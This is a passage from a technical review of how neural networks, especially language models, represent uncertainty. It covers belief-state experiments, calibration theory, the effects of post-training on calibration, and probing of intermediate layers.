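In one task, each sequence gradually reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, too many to memorise. When a new input appears, the correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't yet occurred, so after 16 pairs the four remaining outputs should get 25% each. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model (the same kind of source as Mess3) with five states and five symbols. The sequence begins with a description of that model's probabilities, which the network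 has to apply. A third task is linear regression with noisy data.

The measure of success was the average difference between the entropy of the network's output and the entropy of the correct distribution. Four kinds of network, all trained with cross-entropy, produced these errors in bits:

| Network | Pairing task | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba (a recurrent design whose updates depend on the input) | 0.010 | 0.024 |
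| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Another transformer of almost the same size, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as optimised for the task, did far better on the hidden Markov models. Its error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the length used in training, and rose smoothly to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so the team also compared the probabilities directly and found a divergence of 0.0001 nats. In the regression task, the transformer's divergence was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for a feedforward network of the same size.

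All four networks were trained with the same loss function, but two of them missed the correct probabilities badly on hidden Markov models. This illustrates Błasiok and colleagues' warning about restricted families of networks.

The paper is inconsistent about what the network had to output in the hidden Markov experiments, and this affects how much the results reveal about intermediate layers. In one passage, the network predicts the next symbol, which makes the belief about the hidden state an intermediate result. In another, the network is trained with supervision to predict the hidden state itself, and the entropy measure is that of the belief. If the second description is right, the belief is the output, and its accuracy doesn't show whether next-token training produces beliefs.

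### A curve ordered by entropy

Agarwal and colleagues also projected the attention outputs of the pairing-task transformer onto the directions of greatest variance and coloured each point by the correct entropy. After 100,000 training steps, the low-entropy points were bunched together. After 150,000 steps, they lay along a smooth curve in order of entropy. The attention patterns barely changed over the same period, but the network's probabilities became more accurate. Most of that improvement came near the end of the sequence, where few outputs remain.

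This looks like the sort of scale on which a layer might register its uncertainty, but the task makes it hard to be sure. For a new input, the correct entropy is

log₂(20 − number of pairs seen)

which is 4.3 bits at the start, 3.3 bits after 10 pairs and 2 bits after 16. It depends only on the position in the sequence. The network receives a position signal with every token, so a curve ordered by position would also be ordered by entropy. Walker and colleagues' criterion of specificity calls for cases in which the two come apart. Repeated inputs could supply some, since the network then knows the answer and the entropy falls to zero at any position. Agarwal and colleagues do report accurate predictions for repeated inputs, but they don't use them to separate entropy from position in the curve.

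They also found that removing any one layer increased the error in the pairing task more than tenfold, so the network needed all its layers. But removing a layer destroys everything it computes, so the loss of accuracy can't be traced to a signal for entropy.

Their results for Mamba suggest that a network may not need an entropy scale. On the hidden Markov models, Mamba was more accurate than the comparison transformer, and its final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. But a linear probe for entropy explained only 40% of the variance.

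In Mess3, a linear probe for entropy could find almost nothing even in a network with a perfect linear code for its beliefs. Entropy is zero at all three corners of the belief triangle and highest in the middle, but a linear function that is zero at every corner is zero everywhere in between. Conversely, a network that encodes entropy might not encode which states are in doubt. A test for one can therefore easily miss the other. This matters for large models, where the correct beliefs are unknown and researchers often have to look for entropy instead.

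### What the gradient equations derive

In a companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) ask why cross-entropy training should produce such structures. They analyse a single attention head whose output goes straight to the softmax.

If the model gives "Paris" 70% and "Brussels" 30%, and the text continues with "Paris", the gradient of the loss is −0.3 for the "Paris" logit and +0.3 for the "Brussels" logit. Backpropagating these output errors through the output matrix gives a vector u_i at position i. Moving the head's output in the opposite direction to u_i reduces the loss.

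The head's output is a weighted average of vectors called values, v_j, from the positions it reads. Let α_ij be the weight that position i puts on position j, and s_ij the score from which softmax calculates that weight. The equations are

change in v_j = −η Σ_i α_ij u_i

∂L/∂s_ij = α_ij (b_ij − Σ_k α_ik b_ik), with b_ij = u_i · v_j

where η is the learning rate. By the first equation, each value moves in the direction that would reduce the errors of the positions that read it, and the heaviest readers have the most influence. By the second, a position shifts its attention towards values that reduce its error more than the current average does. The two changes reinforce each other. A useful value attracts more attention, and more attention makes it more useful to the same readers.

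The argument up to this point is ordinary calculus and is exact for the simplified head. Agarwal and colleagues then compare the process to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to groups and moving each group's centre, but they say this is an interpretation. They also argue that once attention has settled, the values will keep moving and come to lie on a low-dimensional curve ordered by something like entropy. They did not derive that ordering mathematically but measured it in the pairing task, where position could also explain it.

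Their simulations support the more modest claims. On a simple sequence task, they compared ordinary training with a version that gave the values a learning rate ten times higher. The second version took 430 steps to reach the loss that ordinary training reached in 1,000, as one might expect if values are the slower part to learn. Both versions used cross-entropy, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that loss.

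The derivation also gives cross-entropy a smaller role than the paper's subtitle, *How Cross-Entropy Sculpts Bayesian Manifolds*, suggests. The loss enters only through the errors at the output. Under squared error on the probabilities, which is also a proper scoring rule, the errors for "Paris" and "Brussels" would be −0.25 and +0.25, and the equations for values and scores would stay the same. The two losses differ more after a confident mistake. If the model gave the correct token only 1% and the wrong one 99%, cross-entropy would produce an error of −0.99 and squared error only −0.04. This difference could well affect how quickly a network learns, or whether it learns a given structure at all, but the equations don't show which structures would differ.

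### Comparing losses directly

The direct test of whether cross-entropy matters is to train the same architecture on the same data under different losses and compare the intermediate layers. None of the transformer studies described here does this. Agarwal and colleagues varied the architecture and the learning rates, and the belief-state studies varied the source. The closest comparison is by Orhan and Ma, who replaced squared error with absolute error in their small networks and found that the frozen hidden layer remained just as useful.

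Mess3 would suit such an experiment. One transformer could learn from cross-entropy, another from squared error on the probabilities, and a third from a loss that depends only on whether its best guess is right. The same output minimizes the first two losses, so any difference between those networks would come from how they trained. The third network would be more informative because its output needs no probabilities, so a belief code in its layers couldn't be a by-product of the output.

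There is reason to expect graded evidence in the third network too. The best guess for the next token is B after AB and A after AAB, so even a network that only had to guess correctly would have to weigh one A differently from two. If it contained the full triangle of beliefs, the structure of the data would be a better explanation than cross-entropy, but if it contained only enough information to pick the most likely next token, cross-entropy would explain more.

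### From five hidden states to language

In the 2024 study, one source had three hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the other had five hidden states and a vocabulary of two. The networks read at most ten tokens at a time. Later studies have relaxed some of these limits. The work on separate beliefs used a vocabulary of 432 tokens and found similar results with sequences of 101 tokens. Ehrlich and colleagues used a vocabulary of up to 59,049 tokens, comparable to that of some language models, but their sequences had only eight tokens. Their vocabulary consisted of every combination of the outputs of a few tiny processes. The hidden structure is still far simpler than that of language.

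Shai and colleagues note that a complete belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream even for a realistic board game, so a language model trained on ordinary text would have to compress it. It could do this by keeping separate beliefs about separate unknowns, which small transformers do seem to favour. But language has no list of hidden states to check those beliefs against, and its unknowns are seldom independent.

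Ehrlich and colleagues consider it an open question whether pretrained language models keep factored beliefs. They argue that answering it first requires a method that can find beliefs in a network when nobody knows the correct ones, and they suggest sparse dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, as a candidate. Researchers can test any such method on the small transformers by hiding the correct beliefs from it and then checking what it finds against them.

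## Calibration of pretrained models and what it implies

Nobody can compute the correct belief state for an ordinary news report, but researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and measure its calibration. This measures only the output, so any conclusion about the intermediate layers depends on an argument about what a network needs to produce calibrated output.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

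Most studies report the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. If a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and answers 40 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

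Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case because the whole answer is a single token, the letter of the chosen option. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) both used such questions. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025), this early work found that base models were often calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that larger ones tended to be better calibrated. It also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, often made calibration worse.

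*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended the GPT-4 test to about 20 open-weight models, the newest from August 2025. The questions ranged from general knowledge to graduate-level science. In most model families, the base version was better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one, and errors were larger on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on recall questions.

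The test is somewhat artificial for base models. With the prompt Müller and colleagues chose, base models put on average only 24% of their probability on the four letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. The researchers therefore forced each answer to be a letter and rescaled the four probabilities to sum to one. Their result for base models thus concerns the ratios between the letters' probabilities rather than their original values.

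Other recent work has found similar results. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. The base model was well calibrated on a single wording, and varying the wording did little to improve its calibration. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

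Good calibration doesn't seem to require a large model. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on the narrow task of predicting users' next "like". The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0056 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.0087 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average confidence was 78% when it was right and 66% when it was wrong, so it was not just assigning its average accuracy to every prediction.

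### What post-training changes

Cross-entropy rewards a model for stating 70% when 70% is correct. A reward for correct answers doesn't. Suppose "Paris" is right 70% of the time and "Brussels" 30%, and the model answers "Paris" with probability q. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one nothing, the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 100%. Training on this reward alone would push the model towards certainty even if it had every reason to doubt the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related argument that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. It also attributes some of the overconfidence to the chat format. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the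 user.

Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which they call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception. A polarised model can still have a low ECE. For example, a model that gives 100% every time and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

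Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early and gave polarised probabilities. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families considered several options in their written reasoning, and their calibration was similar to or better than that of base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the split, but they could not test this because they had no access to the developers' methods.

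### When a proper loss yields calibration

Logistic regression is not always well calibrated, although the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, claims that it is by default because it optimises cross-entropy directly. In the earlier example from Błasiok and colleagues, the correct probability rises in steps, and the best logistic curve gives about 79% at x = 0.9, where 50% is correct, and about 90% at x = 1.5, where 100% is correct. Always answering 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but training moves logistic regression away from that solution because doing so lowers the loss.

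Changing each of the curve's 79% outputs to 50% is a simple correction that would reduce the loss, but logistic regression can't make it. Błasiok and colleagues generalize this into a condition they call local optimality, which a model meets when no simple correction to its output probabilities would lower its loss by much. Such a model may still be far from the best possible predictor.

For squared error and two classes, let y be 1 or 0 depending on the class, and let f be the probability the model gives to class 1. A correction η(f) changes f by an amount that depends only on f. It has to be smooth, in the sense that changing f by some amount changes η(f) by no more than that amount. The post-processing gap is the most that such a correction can save:

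pGap = E[(y − f)²] − min E[(y − f − η(f))²]

The smooth calibration error measures how far the model's mistakes can be predicted from its stated probability:

smCE = max E[(y − f) η(f)]

where η is again smooth and lies between −1 and 1. The theorem is

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE

A small gap therefore guarantees a small calibration error, and vice versa. Expanding the square shows that a correction η reduces the expected squared loss by 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]. The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, and subtracting the second can only make the reduction smaller, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let η be any function allowed in the definition of smCE, and let β = E[(y − f)η]. The correction βη then reduces the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β².

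Suppose a model always predicts 70% and is right 60% of the time. Its smooth calibration error is 0.1. Changing 70% to 60% reduces the squared error by 0.01, which equals the lower bound.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for cross-entropy, in which the correction acts on the logit and smCE is redefined to match. The saving then lies between 2 smCE² and 4 smCE. Here those bounds are 0.02 and 0.4, and the actual saving is 0.023 nats.

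The theorem doesn't establish that training reaches a local optimum of this kind, but Błasiok and colleagues give heuristic reasons to think it does. A deep network can represent a smooth correction with a few extra layers, so if one would noticeably improve the loss, the developers or training would probably have found it. Another possibility is that gradient descent implicitly minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity. If the penalty is λ per unit of complexity and a correction adds at most one unit, the post-processing gap is at most λ and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

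These reasons apply to deep networks but not to logistic regression, which can't add layers. They also apply only when loss is low on new data, not just on the training set. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly and were often overconfident on new images. Language models usually train on so much text that their loss on new text stays close to their training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves.

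### Correcting only the output

The corrections in this theorem take only the model's output probability as input. A network could therefore become calibrated by adjusting its last step, without changing the information in earlier layers.

Temperature scaling, for example, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax, so T above 1 makes the model less confident. Dividing the last matrix by T would have the same effect, so the correction can be stored entirely in the weights.

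*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two that use the base model. One feeds the post-trained model's answer to the base model and uses the base model's confidence in it. The other fits a linear map from the post-trained model's final vector to the base model's final vector, then applies the base model's last matrix to the result. The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA.

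| Post-trained model | No correction | One fitted temperature | Mapped final vector | Base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Fitting the temperature requires questions with known answers, which the other methods don't need. But for these questions, a single temperature was about as effective as a whole base model. *BAS* (2026) reports even larger changes on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. A fitted curve that maps raw confidence to corrected confidence reduced ECE from typically 60–90% to low single digits. None of these corrections added an uncertainty code to the original model.

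Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model has an internal code of uncertainty. The evidence is even weaker when the confidence barely varies, as with the predictor that always gives 75%. Poor calibration is also weak evidence that a code is missing, since Llama's overconfident probabilities evidently still contained most of the information needed to produce calibrated ones.

These ECE figures also depend on how confidence is defined. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 90% and 50%, the average is 70%, but the probability of producing both is 45%. Cross-entropy training gives no direct reason to expect the average to match the model's accuracy.

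### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues make a stronger argument for internal information, based on answers that can be worded in many ways. A model asked where two sides signed an agreement may answer "Paris", "It was Paris" or "The signing took place in Paris". The softmax gives a probability for each token in turn, but not the total probability of all the answers that mean Paris.

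Nakkiran and colleagues estimated that total by drawing 50 answers to each question directly from the model's probabilities and grouping those with the same meaning. Comparing strings was often enough for mathematical answers, but for full sentences and trivia they used another language model to extract or compare the answers. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, semantic confidence is 70%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Semantic calibration means, for example, that among questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers, that group is correct 70% of the time.

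Next-token training doesn't obviously produce this. A model can be calibrated on individual tokens overall because errors in different contexts cancel out, yet still be overconfident in the answers those tokens add up to. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that semantic calibration arises when the model can predict its own distribution over meanings before it starts to answer. Their case has several steps with different kinds of support:

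| If | Then | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The model can predict its own distribution over meanings | Correcting its semantic confidence is easy to learn | Proof that a small circuit can represent the correction, but not that training finds it |
| The correction is easy to learn | Pretraining leaves no such correction that would lower the loss | Assumption, with partial theoretical support |
| No such correction would lower the loss | The model is semantically calibrated | Proof in both directions |
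| The model can predict its own distribution over meanings | The model is semantically calibrated | Experiments |

The proved equivalence extends the result of Błasiok and colleagues from stated probabilities to groups of answers. Let s be the model's semantic confidence. A correction multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by e^τ and then rescales all answers so that their probabilities sum to one. For questions with confidence s, the average loss changes at a rate of

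s − accuracy

as τ moves away from zero. If confidence is 70% and accuracy 60%, lowering τ reduces the loss. If the two are equal, no value of τ does, because the loss is convex in τ.

The assumption about pretraining is harder to assess. Correcting 70% to 60% would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question, but correcting 70% to 68% would reduce it by only about 0.001. Training plausibly removes large errors of this kind, but the pressure to remove small ones is weaker.

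### Why a correction calls for self-prediction

A language model can't raise or lower the probability of an entire answer directly. It has to do so one token at a time, which is where self-prediction comes in. Suppose the model would answer "Paris" in some wording 70% of the time, but should do so 60% of the time. Let g be the probability that its answer will mean Paris if it produces a particular token next. The corrected probability of that token is proportional to

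original probability × [1 + (e^τ − 1)g]

Here e^τ has to be about 0.64, which changes the odds of a Paris answer from 7 to 3 to 3 to 2. With three possible first tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will then mean Paris | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 100% | 34.3% |
| "Brussels" | 10% | 0% | 13.3% |
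| "The" | 50% | 60% | 52.4% |

After "The", the model also has to reduce the chance of a Paris answer from 60% to 49.1%, which brings the overall chance of a Paris answer to 60%. The original first-token probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50% don't include the original overall chance of 70%, which determines how much correction the model needs, or the original 60% chance of Paris among answers that begin with "The". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the correction if it receives these two quantities along with the original token probabilities.

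This is a better reason than next-token calibration to expect information about uncertainty inside the network. The information concerns a range of possible answers, most of which the model will never write.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. In each prompt, the researchers included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of reasoning.

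Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation. This held for short answers and full sentences, and for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters as well as much larger ones. More accurate base models were not noticeably better calibrated.

The full-sentence results matter more here because the model has to divide its probability among many wordings and still give the right total to each meaning. When a model answers in one word, its distribution over meanings is almost the same as its distribution over outputs, so predicting the distribution over meanings requires little more than answering.

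A single model was also calibrated on each of several datasets. This is harder than calibration on average, because a model that was overconfident in mathematics and underconfident in trivia could still appear calibrated on the combined data. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that the same theory covers this case if the model can distinguish the types of question. That requires information beyond the stated probability, but a label for the question type might be enough.

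They also tested self-prediction directly. For each GSM8K question, they sampled 50 answers from the base model, kept only the final values, and trained an adapted model on them. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The adapted model had to produce the final values immediately, even if the base model had reached them by reasoning. It was trained on the base model's wrong answers too, so the test didn't require knowing the correct answers.

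The measure of success was

KL gap = loss of the adapted model − entropy of the base model's answers

where a gap of zero means perfect self-prediction. The researchers did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three answer styles. Base models with a small gap were well calibrated, and those with a large gap were not.

The correlation supports the theory, but it comes from 15 points from one model family and one dataset. The points with large gaps were the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. The test therefore mostly compares answers with reasoning to answers without it, and these also differ in other ways, such as length.

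### Where semantic calibration fails

The theory assumes a proper loss, so it doesn't imply that models will be calibrated after reinforcement learning. Many of the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between the base model Mistral 7B and two models derived from it. One had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers with cross-entropy. The other had this fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones and doesn't use a proper loss. The model trained with direct preference optimisation was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

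Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration, however. Tan and colleagues found worse calibration on TriviaQA after each post-training stage of Olmo 2. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also lists supervised fine-tuning among the causes of poor calibration. This may be because cross-entropy favours calibration on the fine-tuning text, which may be quite different from trivia questions. The models fine-tuned to predict "likes" were tested on the task they were trained for and did very well.

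Chain of thought challenges self-prediction more directly, because a model often can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 chains end in the right answer and the rest in various wrong ones, semantic confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer on such questions may nearly always be right. To correct this underconfidence, the model would have to favour reasoning that leads to the common answer before it had worked out what that answer was.

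Müller and colleagues reached a different conclusion about long reasoning. In 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, agreement between sampled answers was well calibrated even on difficult science questions. The experiments are hard to compare because Müller and colleagues tested no base models in this part of their study, and on multiple-choice questions they asked the models to judge each option separately. One of their main measures was also the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if a model is consistently underconfident. Their results still suggest that chain of thought doesn't always prevent semantic calibration.

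### How far the argument reaches

Nakkiran and colleagues say informally that a semantically calibrated model must "know" how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer before it chooses the wording. But their formal argument is that self-prediction leads to calibration, and calibration can also arise in other ways. In the lookup network described earlier, multiplying the stored next-token probabilities along each answer gives the correct probability of that answer, so the totals for each meaning are also correct. The network would be semantically calibrated without any unit that represented a total.

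A real model can't store every context, so it needs a more general way to keep its answers calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Self-prediction is a plausible one, and it fits the experiments reasonably well. That fit is evidence that information about the model's own answer distribution is accessible in many base models, at least for questions they can answer immediately.

Calibration doesn't show which layer contains the information about uncertainty or in what form. In the Paris example, the correction lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.44 and that of "The" by 0.24, and leaves "Brussels" unchanged. Training could build these shifts into the calculation of the logits without the network representing 70% as a separate quantity. The circuit in the proof can be added after the original network, so the proof places no requirement on an intermediate layer, such as layer 10 of 40.

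The LoRA test doesn't show where the information is either, because Nakkiran and colleagues added trainable weights to all the linear layers. The adapted model could therefore compute something that the original activations did not contain in a usable form. This is less likely with a small adapter than with full retraining, but the test is still not a readout from a frozen layer.

Self-prediction also doesn't estimate whether an answer is right, since a model could predict its own wrong answers almost perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions, because its answers differ from those a model would predict from its training text.

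## Reading uncertainty from the intermediate layers of pretrained models

Researchers have two main ways of reading an intermediate layer's activations to learn whether the layer holds information about uncertainty.

### Probes and lenses

One is the linear probe, fitted here to quantities such as the entropy of the model's output or how much its sampled answers disagree.

The other is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the vector h_ℓ after layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

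q_ℓ = softmax(U norm(h_ℓ))

Here U is the last matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation step. This needs no fitting and is possible because every layer adds to the same residual stream. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) uses the lens to compute an uncertainty score at each layer and reports that an uncertainty signal emerges at intermediate layers.

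The lens and a probe can disagree. Suppose layer 20 holds the log-odds of 0.85 in favour of "Paris" over "Brussels", but along a direction that only later layers turn into logits. The lens may then give 50% for each city, while a probe could recover the 0.85 exactly. A poor lens reading therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. The tuned lens, a later variant, adds a fitted linear map at each layer to correct for such differences. It is trained to match the model's own final distribution, so it is in effect a probe for the output.

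Either method may read uncertainty accurately even if the model has no separate internal code for it. The layer may hold an early version of the output, which adds no information beyond the softmax. The probe may respond to hard questions, rare words or positions in the text, which tend to correlate with uncertainty. Or the input may carry so much information about uncertainty that a probe would succeed even on an untrained network.

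### Knowable and unknowable tokens

A small language model may be unsure how to continue both "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". More knowledge would resolve the uncertainty in the first case but not in the second, which has many natural continuations. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small model's activations distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

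Nobody knows the true distribution for ordinary text, so a larger model from the same family stood in for it, for example LLaMA with 65 billion parameters for LLaMA with 7 billion. Uncertainty counted as knowable if the small model was uncertain about a token and the large one was almost certain, and as roughly unknowable if both were uncertain. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model couldn't have memorised it.

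The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well just by reading the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on tokens from narrow bands of that entropy, such as between 2 and 3. Within a band, the small model's entropy barely predicts the large model's. They also balanced the data so that each preceding token occurred equally often in both classes.

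Linear probes still reached an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random knowable case than to a random unknowable one, so guessing would yield 0.5. Probes trained on Wikipedia reached an AUROC above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. But the main test is the easiest version of the task, because it leaves out cases where the large model's entropy was low but not close to zero.

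The bands are the strongest control described here against output entropy as the explanation. Difficulty is harder to rule out because the knowable tokens were often dates, people and technical terms, so a probe might detect that a specific fact comes next without tracking how uncertain the model is about it. The transfer to code suggests that the probe doesn't just rely on cues specific to Wikipedia, but a stricter test would compare only tokens of the same type, such as dates that the large model can predict and dates that it can't.

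Ahdritz and colleagues also had some success without reading activations. They showed the small model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate answers, then repeated the prompt. The model should copy the answer more readily if its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The distinction can therefore be partly drawn from outputs too, although it takes several of them.

### Answers the model has not yet written

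In the earlier example of an answer that could begin with "Paris", "Brussels" or "The", the first-token probabilities were 40%, 10% and 50%, which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. The answer meant Paris 70% of the time and Brussels 30%, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats. The next-token softmax doesn't directly give this second figure.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy by sampling answers, labels each question as high or low entropy, and trains probes to predict that label from hidden states. Probes on mid-to-late layers worked across several models and datasets. They also worked on the last token of the question, before the model began answering. Unlike the LoRA test by Nakkiran and colleagues, these probes leave the network unchanged.

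The semantic entropy probes predicted hallucinations better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct when tested on new tasks, but worse on the original task. This is probably because correctness probes learn which kinds of question are difficult in a particular dataset. Semantic entropy probes may do some of this too, since a probe that recognised obscure subjects would often predict disagreement among answers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the approach with linear and nonlinear probes and finds that both work, with better results in later layers.

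Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried to recover a whole distribution of answers instead of a high or low label. Llama 3.2 3B wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice mathematics problems. At each token of a solution, they substituted the most likely alternative tokens, sampled completions from each, and weighted the final answers by the alternatives' probabilities. This gave the distribution of answers the model could still reach from that point. In one problem about the sale of a book, the distribution swung from the correct answer, a 3% profit, to a 3% loss when the model wrote "loss" as the 114th token.

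A linear probe on the activations predicted these distributions with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.11 nats at layer 8. Always naming the most common answer gave 0.85, and a uniform guess gave 1.53. The text itself also contains information about the answer a solution will reach, so Zur and colleagues ran a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on the same text and trained a probe on its activations, which gave 0.19.

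So a model that had only read the text could provide about nine tenths of the improvement over the most common answer. The remaining 0.08 nats may reflect information specific to Llama, but the two models also differ in size and design, and the result is an average over just ten problems. Token position could also inflate the probes' performance, because the held-out tokens used for testing apparently came from the same solutions as the training tokens. In the book problem, a probe that only distinguished tokens before the 114th from those after it would do quite well. Gemma's activations also carry position, so comparing the models partly controls for this.

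### Surprise at the previous token

In an informal forum experiment, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, Drori fitted a linear map from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B at each token to the logit the model had given that token one position earlier. At the token "Paris", for example, the map has to recover how strongly the model had predicted "Paris". In the second half of the network, except for the last layer, the map explained more than 60% of the variance.

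Drori called this a quick experiment and didn't find the result very surprising. The post reports no control for token frequency, which matters because the activations identify the current token. If common tokens tend to receive higher logits than rare ones, a probe could do fairly well by learning an average for each token. Raw logits also include a constant shared by all tokens, which softmax cancels, so part of the explained variance may be unrelated to confidence. A better target would be the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability for that token.

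### Agreement between layers

Two answers can have the same final probability even though one formed gradually across the layers and the other appeared only in the last few. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) suspected that the answer that formed gradually is more likely to be right. If so, the intermediate layers would contain information about reliability that the output probability lacks.

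They studied tool calls, the commands a language model writes to operate other software. They used the logit lens to decode a complete call from every layer, measured how similar each decoded call was to the final one, and trained a classifier on these similarities and the model's output confidence. For comparison, they fitted a curve that converted output confidence alone into a probability that the call was correct.

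Both methods were well calibrated, so the more useful measure is how well a system would score using the estimates to decide which calls to execute. A correct call scores 1 point, no call scores 0, and a wrong call incurs a penalty. The table gives the average score over a wide range of penalties for the version with a random forest classifier.

| Model | Fitted output confidence | With layer agreement | With layer agreement, on unfamiliar tools |
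|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

Layer agreement improved the score for all three models when the classifier had trained on the same 50 tools. On tools it hadn't seen, most of the gain disappeared, and for two models the score was worse than that of output confidence. A logistic regression transferred somewhat better, but its scores of 0.114, 0.061 and 0.064 were close to those in the first column. Subramani and colleagues present this as successful generalisation, and the estimates remain usable, but the drop also suggests that the classifier had partly learned which tools the model handles badly.

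Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, measure agreement between layers by applying a softmax to each layer's activation vector and computing the divergence between every pair of layers. The resulting "probabilities" belong to hidden units, not tokens or answers, so they aren't beliefs about anything. A classifier then uses these divergences to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

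Within a dataset, layer agreement was slightly worse than a linear probe at detecting errors, by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, but on new datasets it was better by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Badash and colleagues leave entropy and other simple output measures out of their main comparison because they consider them brittle, so the results are little help in judging whether layer agreement adds anything to the softmax.

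### How strong the output baseline is

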